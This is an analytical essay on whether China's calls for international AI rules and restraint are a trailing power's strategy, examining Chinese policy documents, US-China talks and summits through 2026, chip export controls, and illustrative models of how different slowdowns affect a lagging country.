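# Chinese calls for AI restraint: are they the strategy of a trailing power?

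## The claim, its versions and who holds them

China's government regularly calls for international rules on artificial intelligence. Its foreign ministry published a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, its premier asked for a global framework in July 2025, and in July 2026 President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that governments must take measures "to forestall loss of control". MIRI's memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects more than a dozen such statements by Chinese officials and scientists. MIRI is an American nonprofit that wants an international halt to building superhuman AI.

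Many people in Washington distrust China's calls for AI restraint as self-serving. They reason that a slowdown helps whoever is behind, and that China is behind the United States in AI. On this trailing-power reading of Chinese AI diplomacy, China calls for restraint or safety cooperation because it is behind and would gain if the leader slowed down. Restraint here means any limit on how fast or how far AI capabilities develop, which is narrower than dialogue, shared standards or aid.

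The claim that China's calls for AI restraint are a trailing power's strategy needs three premises. The first is that a limit on AI would leave China better placed against the United States than no limit would. The second is that China's leaders believe this. The third is that this belief explains the calls, so that leaders without it would make no calls or ask for something else. A limit could help China without its leaders believing it would, and they could believe it would and be wrong. They could also be right and still call for restraint for another reason, such as fear of AI itself. Most of the public argument is about the first premise, probably because people can argue about it without knowing what China's leaders think.

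### The frontier, chips and export controls

The frontier is the most capable AI models at a given time, and American companies build most of them. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, a round of expert comments from mid-2026, cites Stanford University's AI Index as showing a narrow American lead. Chris McGuire's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, puts the lead at eight months. Observers disagree about whether it is growing or shrinking. One ChinaFile contributor thought the gap was widening. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of comments on Xi's Shanghai speech, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group described Chinese models as approaching the frontier.

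China arguably leads in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, modify and run, and the ChinaFile editors think it may also be ahead in industrial use of AI. Chinese companies release many of their best models as open-weight, while American companies mostly keep theirs private.

China's weak point in AI is its supply of advanced chips. Companies train and run frontier models on very large numbers of specialised processors, the best of which come from the American designer Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. US export controls limit the sale to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. McGuire expects China to produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power in 2026 as American firms have. Chinese companies get around the controls by smuggling chips, renting them through foreign cloud services, and training their own models on the outputs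 of stronger American ones, a practice known as distillation. But the controls still hold them back. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a visit to the Shanghai conference, where practitioners placed the processors of Huawei, China's main supplier, about two generations behind the leading foreign ones. Chinese labs still did most of their frontier training on Nvidia-class hardware, through partners abroad.

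So China could want Washington to slow frontier AI development in the US, or to allow China more chips. Critics of Chinese AI diplomacy often treat these as a single aim, although they call for different behaviour in negotiations.

### Slowing the leader

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg state the trailing-power reading about as directly as anyone has. Dodge is a research scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They think China has "a strong preference" for international arms control on AI, and they give two reasons.

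One reason Dodge and Hochberg give is that Beijing intends to cheat. They argue that American companies would obey a limit because American courts and agencies enforce treaties, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not obey it. They compare this to Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty and to Soviet conduct under Cold War agreements. Their other reason is that China knows it is behind, above all in foundation models (the large general-purpose models that other products build on) and in the hardware to run them. China would gain if everyone else slowed down while it tried to speed up.

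Only the second reason depends on China trailing. Under the first, a government that could break a limit unnoticed while its rival kept to it would benefit whether it was ahead or behind. The second reason also depends on the first, because Dodge and Hochberg describe a slowdown that China does not comply with. Their argument leaves open whether a limit that both sides kept would also favour China.

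The article's evidence for the motive is thin. It points to China's record in trade agreements and to the history of arms control, but cites no Chinese document or official for either reason. The middle of the article is mostly about verification. It argues that inspectors cannot count AI as they count missiles, because AI is a general-purpose capability and the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign. It also describes China's new World AI Cooperation Organization as useful to a "fast-follower", which could impose "technological diffusion and regulatory delay on the leader". That phrase covers both aims, since diffusion gets China the technology and delay slows the United States. According to a footnote, Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote this middle part and the authors edited it. The article's advice is to deny China the inputs to AI and to go as fast as possible.

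The popular form of the argument spread in September 2026, after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow frontier development. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argued that a country can win the AI race either by owning the open-weight model that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first. Leavy believes Amodei's plan, which calls for inspectors inside labs and tests before release, would damage American chances at both. He adds that China already leads in open-weight models, citing three billion downloads in six months for the Chinese model Qwen. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, reports that President Donald Trump went further and denounced a "sick conspiracy" to constrain AI that would only benefit China.

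Some think tanks make a milder version of the claim. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks with Beijing on subjects such as crisis channels, but opposes signing any enforceable agreement. It argues that other countries could catch up if the United States limited its own firms. It cites as warnings Japan, which left the interwar naval treaties and built warships freely, and the Soviet Union, which signed the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly built a huge weapons programme.

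Leavy and the R Street Institute argue that American restraint would help China, but this argument does not address China's motives, since China could benefit from restraint it never asked for. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a different argument on 8 September, in a remark that the Center for American Progress quotes: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." His point is that China would not comply with a pause. That argument would hold even if China had never said anything about AI governance.

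Trump's remarks that month are hard to reconcile. Lee reports that shortly before meeting Xi in Washington, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. If a slowdown would benefit only China, and China does not want one, then either Chinese leaders are turning down an advantage or they do not see it as one. Either way, this casts doubt on the premise that they believe restraint would help them, at least for the kind of slowdown then on offer.

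### Gaining access

McGuire's account of Chinese motives avoids that difficulty because it does not require China to want a slowdown. He is well placed to give such an account, having led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Joe Biden and served as the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia during the first Trump administration. He wrote the article before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026.

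McGuire's argument starts with the view that Beijing fears falling further behind the United States far more than it fears terrorists or criminals getting hold of dangerous models. A smaller gap would let China use its own AI to threaten the United States in cyberattacks and in military and intelligence operations, and would send more of the profits to Chinese companies. China therefore works hard to close the gap, including through smuggling and distillation. Chinese companies and leaders have repeatedly called export controls the biggest constraint on their AI development. An American request for safety talks then gives China a chance to ask for concessions in return. On this account, China agrees to discuss safety in order to get technology.

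McGuire's main evidence is the only official dialogue held under Biden, in Geneva in 2024, where by his account the Americans brought technical experts and the Chinese brought diplomats who complained about chips. He also points to Chinese military writers who have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and who have blamed Soviet concessions to Washington for part of the Soviet decline. He adds that China never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which he thinks taught American and Soviet leaders to negotiate seriously. He concludes that China will not accept real limits as long as it thinks it can catch up and does not fear being punished for breaking them. He therefore recommends tightening the controls and widening the American lead.

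McGuire allows for some common ground. Both countries would suffer if a non-state group built a biological weapon with an AI model, and in 2024 both agreed that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

China clearly wants chips. Graylin and colleagues also heard this in Shanghai, where the most frequent request was for Washington to take Chinese firms off its sanctions and export-control lists. It is harder to show that China wants safety talks in order to get chips. A government that raises a grievance in every meeting will raise it in safety meetings too, so one round of talks is not enough to establish whether safety was a pretext. McGuire is also defending the kind of controls he worked on in government.

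Dodge and Hochberg write that China strongly wants AI arms control, while McGuire writes that China views it "with extreme skepticism". Tong Zhao, an arms-control expert at the Carnegie Endowment, gives McGuire some support. He told *The Economist*, for its May 2026 article *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition*, that Chinese strategists generally distrust agreements with a technologically superior side. The "unequal treaties" of the nineteenth century left officials wary of any deal that might lock China into second place. If Zhao is right, being behind makes a government less willing to accept limits, which is close to the opposite of what the slow-the-leader version requires. That version could still hold if China planned to sign a treaty and cheat, but then China ought to be pressing for treaties.

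### Other explanations

The simplest alternative is that Chinese leaders and their advisers are worried about AI. The MIRI memo is the fullest case for this. China's ambassador to the United Nations warned in 2023 of "a runaway wild horse" and asked that humans keep the ability to press a stop button. In the September 2026 edition of its framework, TC260, the country's main AI standards body, wrote that AI showed a self-accelerating trend and listed deception and disobedience among the risks of models. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models in the 2025 edition. A technical standards document is better evidence of worry than a speech at a summit, because its main readers are Chinese companies and regulators and it does little to impress Americans.

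The meaning of "safety" in China is less certain. The Chinese term *anquan* means both safety and security. Lee notes that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six kinds of AI risk in a September 2026 essay, beginning with the risk to political security from hostile forces using fake video and automated accounts to stir up unrest. Contacts close to the regulators told Graylin that the working definition of safety is security and control of information, and that Chinese labs mostly treat safety as a matter of compliance. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing for DigiChina, said that Xi's speech contained his first known reference to loss of control over AI specifically, but she thought it unclear whether he meant what Western safety researchers mean.

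Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke went further in The Wire China in 2025, arguing that China is not racing towards artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work) and cares more about spreading AI through its economy. If so, China would have less to gain from slower American progress at the frontier, and the trailing-power reading would be much weaker. But their essay predates the Chinese frontier releases of 2026, and a government can put adoption first and still dislike being behind.

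Another explanation is that China talks about governance to win standing and customers among countries that have no frontier labs. The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in Shanghai in July 2026, has 29 founding members. They include Russia and Brazil but not the United States, Britain or the European Union, according to Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?* (2026). Xi also offered 5,000 training places to people from developing countries. DigiChina's Johanna Costigan says that policymakers in Washington will dismiss such language but "are not the target audience".

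Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) give a more hostile account of the same behaviour in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*. They expect China's approach to governance, as it spreads, to lower barriers for Chinese companies that export AI and raise costs for American ones. This is self-interest, but not of a kind specific to a trailing power, because a leading country would also want to write the rules.

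Chinese officials may object to export controls simply because they regard them as unjust, and say so wherever they can, including in documents about AI governance. In McGuire's version, by contrast, safety talk is a means of getting the controls lifted. Several people whom Graylin met turned the American argument around by saying that if Washington really cared about safety, it would let Chinese labs have more computing power, because labs that are short of it cut corners on testing. That belief is convenient for them, but it is not obviously false.

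Chinese commentators apply the trailing-power reasoning to the United States. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* describes Chinese observers who think that America seeks negotiations and guardrails when its technological lead is small, and relies on pressure when its lead is large. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that experts in the state-run *Global Times* see the American calls for a slowdown as an attempt to preserve an American lead. Each side therefore suspects the other of using restraint to win. If winning means improving one's relative position, the same slowdown cannot help both sides, so either one side has misjudged its interests or the two have different kinds of slowdown in mind.

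### Mixed motives and what would tell them apart

A self-interested motive does not rule out a sincere fear. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that in a single September weekend, China's minister of state security set out the dangers of AI while Beijing turned down American calls for a slowdown. A government that feared both AI and losing ground would act this way. The motive and the fear can even have the same cause, and China has one real fear of advanced AI because it is behind. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Mythos from the public because it was so good at finding holes in software, and Chinese officials asked for access without success. One ChinaFile contributor thought the prospect of such a tool being used against China was likely to keep the leadership awake at night.

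For this reason, proof that China would benefit from restraint does not show that its concern is false, nor does proof of concern show that China would accept a limit that hurt its interests. Evidence helps to decide between the explanations only if it is more likely under one than under the other. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of an observation if one explanation is true by its probability if the rival is true. Suppose a frightened government would give a speech like Xi's nine times in ten, and a merely calculating one eight times in ten. The ratio is then 9 to 8, so the speech should hardly change anyone's mind. The explanations differ more in what they imply about what China asks for, how it would answer a real offer, and how catching up would affect its position.

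| Explanation | What China should ask for | Its answer to an offer of mutual slowdown | If China catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wants the leader slowed | Limits that bind the American frontier | Accept, or haggle over terms (and perhaps cheat) | The calls fade |
| It wants access to technology | Talks, with chips on the agenda | Refuse limits, ask for chips first | The calls fade once it no longer needs American chips |
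| It fears AI risk | Testing, warning systems, limits that bind China too | Engage, even at some cost | The calls continue or grow |
| It wants standing and markets | UN forums, aid, bodies based in China | Avoid a deal between two powers that leaves its partners out | The calls continue |
| It objects to export controls | An end to the controls, in every forum | Make their removal a condition | The complaint lasts as long as the controls do |

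The rows for access and for objection to export controls are nearly the same, and public records probably can't separate them cleanly. The rows for slowing the leader and for fear of AI risk differ most in the last column, and Lu's comment for DigiChina already provides some evidence on that difference. She writes that decision makers in Beijing treated the safety of foundation models as a distant, low priority when Chinese models lagged, and that the rhetoric became more serious as the models approached the frontier. A simple trailing-power reading predicts the opposite. But her observation is weaker evidence than it seems, because AI everywhere became more dangerous over the same years, and Lu herself suggests that a country selling models abroad gains from sounding responsible.

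Explanations that combine motives are the hardest to test, since a government with several motives can act in many different ways. But if Chinese leaders are both worried about AI and competitive, they should agree readily to measures that don't affect their chances of catching up, such as keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions, and grow more reluctant the more a measure threatens those chances.

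## What Chinese officials have asked for, in documents and in talks

The trailing-power reading depends on the premise that China calls for restraint. That premise is easier to check than China's motives, because the government has published its main statements on AI governance in English. Requests in these statements could be of four kinds. The first would be limits on capability, meaning that AI development should be slowed, capped or stopped. The second is safety testing and control, which includes risk assessment, monitoring, emergency plans and the principle that people stay in charge of AI systems. The third is access to technology and aid, such as open-source software, computing power, training and the removal of trade barriers. The fourth is a voice in rule-making, which usually means a larger role for the United Nations and for developing countries.

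Only limits on capability would slow the United States directly. A testing rule can slow it indirectly by delaying a model's release, but a government that wanted a slower rival would probably ask for more than tests.

### The 2023 Initiative and the 2025 Action Plan

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a meeting of countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. China's ambassador to the United Nations sent it to the Secretary-General a few days later (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023).

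The most pointed passage in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) is about access. China wants all countries, whatever their size or political system, to have the same right to build and use AI. It also wants them to share knowledge and make AI technologies public on open-source terms. It opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development of AI, and disruption of the supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The passage names no country, but it plainly covers US export controls.

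The Initiative also contains real safety requests. It proposes a system for testing and assessing AI based on levels of risk. It asks developers to make AI more explainable and predictable, keep it under human control, and build systems that others can review, monitor and trace. China also supports discussions at the United Nations about an international institution to govern AI, with more say for developing countries.

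The document does not ask anyone to slow down. Its call to "adopt a gradual approach" is about how countries should make rules, and it appears alongside calls for wide participation and consensus. The document comes closest to urging restraint when it discusses military AI, saying that "All countries, especially major countries, should adopt a prudent and responsible attitude" to research, development and application. This covers development as well as use and singles out the major powers, but it sets no limit that anyone could check.

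According to China-US Focus, Beijing has also declined to endorse similar commitments in an American-written declaration on the responsible use of AI by armed forces, which more than 50 other governments back. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) describes the declaration as a commitment to international law, accountability and human oversight in military AI. China may have objected more to who wrote it than to its contents. Either way, a government looking for every opportunity to constrain the United States would have had some reason to sign.

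The Global AI Governance Action Plan followed in July 2025, at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. CNBC's *China releases AI action plan days after the U.S* (2025) reports that Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation there. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) has 13 points. Nine are about building, powering, using or sharing AI. Three deal with technical standards, the UN process and dialogue among companies and researchers, and the remaining point, the tenth, is about safety.

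In much of the plan, China asks countries to move faster on AI. It wants them to "speed up the construction of" clean power, networks, computing power and data centres. It encourages "bold experimentation and exploration" and wants governments to "reduce and remove technology barriers". It says leading AI countries should help developing ones by building infrastructure, setting up joint laboratories and creating shared datasets. On safety, China asks for timely risk assessments, a testing system, shared information about threats, emergency responses, and ways to trace AI services to prevent misuse. These are ordinary regulatory tools, and China does not say that development must wait until they exist.

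In the plan, China asks for the open flow of "non-sensitive" technology resources, and so concedes that governments may withhold sensitive ones. This complicates the reading that China is seeking access to technology. Washington would count advanced chips as sensitive, but Beijing evidently would not, at least when the restrictions fall on China.

### New York and Shanghai, 2026

By 2026 Chinese officials were presenting China more as a supplier of AI technology than as a country seeking it. China Daily's *China Calls for Stronger Intl Cooperation on AI* (2026) describes a meeting at UN headquarters that May, co-chaired by China and Zambia, on using AI to build engineering skills in poorer countries. Chen Jiachang, a vice-minister of science and technology, told the meeting that China accounted for about 60 percent of the world's AI patents and that its open-source communities supported over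 20 million developers. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, said AI must not become "the preserve of rich countries or wealthy elites". He also said that governance must keep pace with technological change, which is a call to speed up rulemaking rather than slow down AI development.

The audience explains some of this. Zambia's ambassador spoke of gaps in computing power, data and finance, and an audience full of governments with those worries does not want to hear about slowing down. A foreign ministry spokeswoman took a similar line in Beijing that June, saying that China's aim was an "open, equal, fair and non-discriminatory environment" for AI development (Zhao, 2026, *China calls for open, inclusive AI development amid concerns over bloc confrontation*).

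Xi's speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 is the most authoritative of these texts. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), he makes four recommendations. The first is that countries should "seize this rare, historic opportunity" to encourage open source and sharing. The second is about safety, where he wants laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI "always under human control". The third is about respect for different civilisations, and the fourth is about the United Nations, shared standards and help for developing countries.

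Xi's complaint about export controls appears in his safety recommendation. Directly after asking for human control of AI, he says that countries should oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. Ng and Chan (2026), in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, identify this as a longstanding Chinese objection to American-led technology restrictions. McGuire could fairly cite the placement as evidence for his view that Beijing mixes safety with access, although a speechwriter would put any sentence about security there.

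Later in the speech, Xi says that governments should "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati points out that he had given a similar warning about future technologies in general at a Politburo study session in January. The English summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), omits the loss-of-control sentence but keeps the call for human control, the objection to American security policy and the offers of training, so the ministry does not seem to have thought the sentence very important.

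Xi describes China's own policy as making sure that "this fine steed of AI gallops with both speed and stability". He does not present safety as a reason to go slower. In 2023, China's UN ambassador had used the image of a runaway horse to warn about AI.

On the day of the speech, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, issued an action plan with other departments. The Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) lists more data, better access to computing power and more open-source development among the plan's aims. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 during the conference and, according to Ng and Chan, claimed it would be the largest open-source model in the world. The new World AI Cooperation Organization may also have a competitive purpose. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng and Chan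 that it could be seen as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led grouping of countries on AI supply chains.

| Text | Limits on capability | Safety testing and control | Access to technology and aid | A voice in rule-making |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | None; a "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI | Tests by level of risk; traceable systems; human control | Equal right to develop AI; open-source release; no supply-chain barriers | Talks on a UN institution; more say for developing countries |
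| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | None | Risk tests; shared threat information; emergency response | Faster building of data centres; fewer technology barriers; joint laboratories | UN as the main channel; international standards |
| Statements at the UN, May 2026 | None | None reported | Open source; workshops and training for poorer countries | Full participation of the Global South |
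| Xi's Shanghai speech, July 2026 | None; measures "to forestall loss of control" | Laws, monitoring, early warning, emergency response; human control | Open source; training places; no "overstretching" of national security | UN role; a framework based on consensus; the new organisation in Shanghai |

### How close the texts come to asking for a slowdown

None of the four texts contains a request to slow or stop AI development. The strongest argument for inferring one is that if AI must always remain under human control, and developers cannot guarantee control of the next generation of models, then it seems to follow that they should not build it yet. Chinese officials do not draw that conclusion in these texts, or specify who would judge whether control was adequate and what should happen if it was not. China's UN ambassador called in 2023 for a "stop button" that would let people halt an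 AI system, but this likewise does not commit anyone to halting the research that produces the next one.

A more concrete proposal came from a less official source. Around the beginning of September 2026, before talks with the Americans, the state broadcaster CCTV published a post that observers widely read as China's conditions. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes it at length, and also mentions that China had proposed "joint testing and possible regulation" of seriously harmful AI capabilities. Regulating capabilities could mean limiting them, so this comes closer to restraint than anything Xi or the foreign ministry has proposed. But the regulation is only "possible", and it would apply to particular dangerous capabilities, so general progress could continue.

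CCTV's two conditions suggest why Beijing worded it so narrowly. The first was that the two sides must distinguish a "genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition". This would protect China from an America that uses safety as an excuse to hold it back, and it would make little sense for a government planning to use the same excuse against America. The second was that Washington must first show, through investigations, disclosure and outside audits, that any rules bind its own companies, above all Anthropic, which would put burdens on the leading side. But CCTV was responding to Americans who wanted China to restrict dangerous models, so this time the request for limits had come from the United States. China's later answer to the American companies' slowdown proposal is part of the same argument.

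### Geneva, May 2024

Officials usually raise more in talks than in speeches, and McGuire relies mainly on the talks in Geneva. Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023 that government experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI, and the experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint document, so the only records are one account from each government and the recollections of people on the American side.

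McGuire contrasts American technical experts with Chinese diplomats. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), the Chinese delegation included the foreign ministry, the Communist Party's foreign affairs office, the science ministry, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator and the industry ministry. The American delegation came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Geopolitechs' *China's readout of the first Sino-U.S. intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, which translates the Chinese account, adds that the head of the foreign ministry's North American department led for China. This only partly supports McGuire's contrast, because a diplomat was in charge but four of the six Chinese bodies deal with technology or the economy. The list of ministries does not show how much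 their delegates knew about AI, and McGuire may well be right that they knew little.

The Chinese account partly supports McGuire's description of what the delegations discussed. It records that China took a "stern stance" on American restrictions, but also that the Chinese delegation presented its views on AI risk, described its domestic measures and argued for the United Nations to lead on global governance. The American statement does not mention export controls. It records that the Americans complained about misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", and PBS News' *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* notes that the American spokeswoman did not elaborate. Neither government's account contains a Chinese request for limits on frontier AI.

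The meeting may have produced little for other reasons. RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), from a Singapore research institute, describes a meeting of mid-level officials at which neither country expected tangible results. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, say the meeting stalled and advise both governments to send senior officials and real technical experts next time. If low expectations and badly matched delegations were enough to prevent progress, the lack of results is weak evidence that China attended only because of chips.

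Tong Zhao offered another motive on the day of the talks. He told the South China Morning Post (2024) that China hoped to gain insight and influence from international discussions, even if the Americans did not want to cooperate on developing AI, and that it also wanted to look like a responsible power. Insight into what the leading country is doing is a kind of access, and it is more useful to a trailing country than to a leading one. But it is worth much less than chips, and every participant in a dialogue hopes for it.

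### Human control of nuclear weapons

The clearest agreement so far came in Lima in November 2024. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records that Biden and Xi agreed on the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the two countries had never said this before (*On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Camp and Bachman, who work at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, judged it the most significant result of the effort that began at Woodside.

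The agreement is a sentence in a readout rather than a treaty, and it has no provision for checking compliance. It restricts one use of AI but not which models either country can develop. The American readout also calls for both countries to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", which is nearly the wording of China's 2023 Initiative. China probably contributed the phrase, and it shows how modest a statement about military restraint has to be for both governments to accept it.

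The nuclear commitment was an American idea. The RSIS commentary, written six months before Lima, mentions a State Department official who had just urged China to match a promise the United States made in 2022. China, which was behind in AI, took some time to agree to a limit that the leading country had asked for. This fits the expectation that a worried but competitive government accepts measures that don't affect its chances of catching up. It doesn't support the claim that China uses such agreements to slow the United States, because Washington had already made the commitment without getting anything in return.

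### The summits of 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and AI came up each time. They put much less in writing than officials have described.

After the Beijing meeting, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026). Asked what kind, he answered, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time." After Anthropic's announcement about the hacking abilities of its Mythos model, his officials had planned to explore a regular channel for discussing AI. Beijing was the first to formally announce that the two governments would hold talks on AI, in a foreign ministry statement on 19 May carried by Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China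 Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that the White House had not yet formally announced anything, although Trump and Bessent had more or less confirmed the talks in interviews.

That eagerness fits McGuire's remark that China has long sought an AI dialogue. A government might seek one to get concessions, to learn about American models, to reduce the risk of an accident, or to be seen as America's equal. The announcement called China and the United States the "two leading AI powers".

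In September, both governments published lists of what they had agreed during Xi's state visit, and the AI items nearly match. Under the seventh item in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two countries would set up an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", hold the next exchange in November, and open a communication channel for AI incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes the same terms from the White House fact sheet.

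The two lists differ on what to call the technology. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese list mentions no such agreement and uses "AI" throughout. The discrepancy is trivial, but it shows why a commitment that only one government reports should be treated with some caution.

Here too the concrete measure seems to have come mainly from Washington. Stan reports that American officials proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, and that Bessent focused on the channel in talks before the summit. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Neither list includes a limit on capability or any relaxation of chip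 controls. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". He was evidently more worried about Chinese ambitions for international rules than about a Chinese plan for a slowdown.

The written record of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November is thinner still. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked both countries to coordinate against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control, and that Trump asked for cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence". It presents neither request as an agreement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the next day Bessent described an agreement that neither country would launch a major military operation without human involvement.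 That would extend the nuclear commitment to conventional war, and it would matter a good deal if China confirmed it, but the Xinhua report does not mention it. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" without describing them.

Trump used the same trip to oppose global AI rules, while Xi urged coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi asked for coordination and human control, as he had in July, and again did not ask for slower AI development. That weakens the interpretation, which an American might draw from the exchange, that a trailing power was asking for rules and the leader was refusing them.

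The timing of the Shenzhen meeting is also a small test of the access version. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions, including on overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. If China discussed safety only to get chips, this would have been a natural moment to withhold cooperation or ask for something in return. In the Chinese account Xi did neither, although he asked both sides to "address each other's concerns" on trade, which may be a polite reference to the controls. Bessent added that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips that Washington does allow them to buy, and he thought China was trying to build its own. The H200 is Nvidia's second tier, so China may still badly want the best chips.

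### Access fits better than slowing the leader

On this evidence, the theory that China calls for AI restraint to slow the United States has a problem, because Chinese officials have mostly not made such calls. If slowing the United States were the purpose of Chinese AI diplomacy, three years of documents and summits should contain at least one clear request for a slowdown. Dodge and Hochberg attribute to Beijing a strong preference for AI arms control, but that preference is hard to find in the Initiative, the Action Plan or Xi's speech.

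China could be trying to slow America indirectly, through UN procedures and safety standards that delay American companies, but this would be a poor method. The Initiative and Xi's speech both call for governance by consensus, which would let the United States block anything it dislikes. The Action Plan also stresses national sovereignty and differences in development. China probably insists on these principles to protect itself from foreign rules, but they also protect American companies.

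The access version fits the evidence better, but only loosely. China asks for open technology and objects to barriers in the 2023 Initiative, the 2025 plan and the Shanghai speech, and in Geneva it objected to the restrictions. But many of the requests for aid are on behalf of poorer countries, with China as the donor, which looks more like a search for standing and customers than for access. And a government that simply resented export controls would object to them too. To show that safety talk is a means of getting chips, one would want a case where China offered a safety measure in exchange for looser controls, or withdrew one when Washington refused. The published accounts of these meetings contain no such case.

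China might welcome an American slowdown even though its officials have not asked for one. They may expect Washington to refuse, or to ask the same of China. Even an explicit request would not settle the motive. The Center for American Progress suggests that the Communist Party probably thinks the greatest danger of an uncontrollable model comes from an American lab rushing under competitive pressure, rather than from Chinese labs, which it believes it has under control. A government that believed this would want American labs to be more careful whether or not it also hoped to overtake them.

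Speeches and readouts also take little effort to produce, and officials write them for particular audiences. Chinese leaders are likely to be franker in discussions that are mostly closed to outsiders. As Arcesati notes, before the Shanghai speech Xi made his fullest remarks on AI in Politburo study sessions, and outsiders see only summaries of these.

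## Which forms of restraint help the side that is behind

Whether China would gain from a slowdown in AI depends on who slows down and under what rules. Leavy and the Chinese experts Qi quotes disagree about which country Amodei's plan would help, perhaps because they picture different slowdowns. China catches up if only American labs slow down, but the American lead may last much longer if everyone slows down and Washington keeps its export controls.

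### Five forms of restraint

Suppose a leading country and a trailing country each gain 14 points a year on an index of AI capability, and the trailing country is eight months, or about 9.3 points, behind. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of the American lead. The table shows where five kinds of restraint would leave the two countries.

| Form of restraint | Points gained per year (leader, laggard) | Gap after one year | Time the laggard then needs to reach the leader's level |
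|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14, 14 | 9.3 points | 8 months |
| The leader alone pauses | 0, 14 | Laggard ahead by 4.7 points | None; it drew level after 8 months |
| Both freeze where they are | 0, 0 | 9.3 points | Never, while the freeze lasts |
| Both stop at the leader's present level | 0, 14 until level | None | None; it drew level after 8 months |
| Both halve their speed | 7, 7 | 9.3 points | 16 months |
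| Both halve their speed, and export controls cost the laggard 2 more points a year | 7, 5 | 11.3 points | 27 months, and rising |

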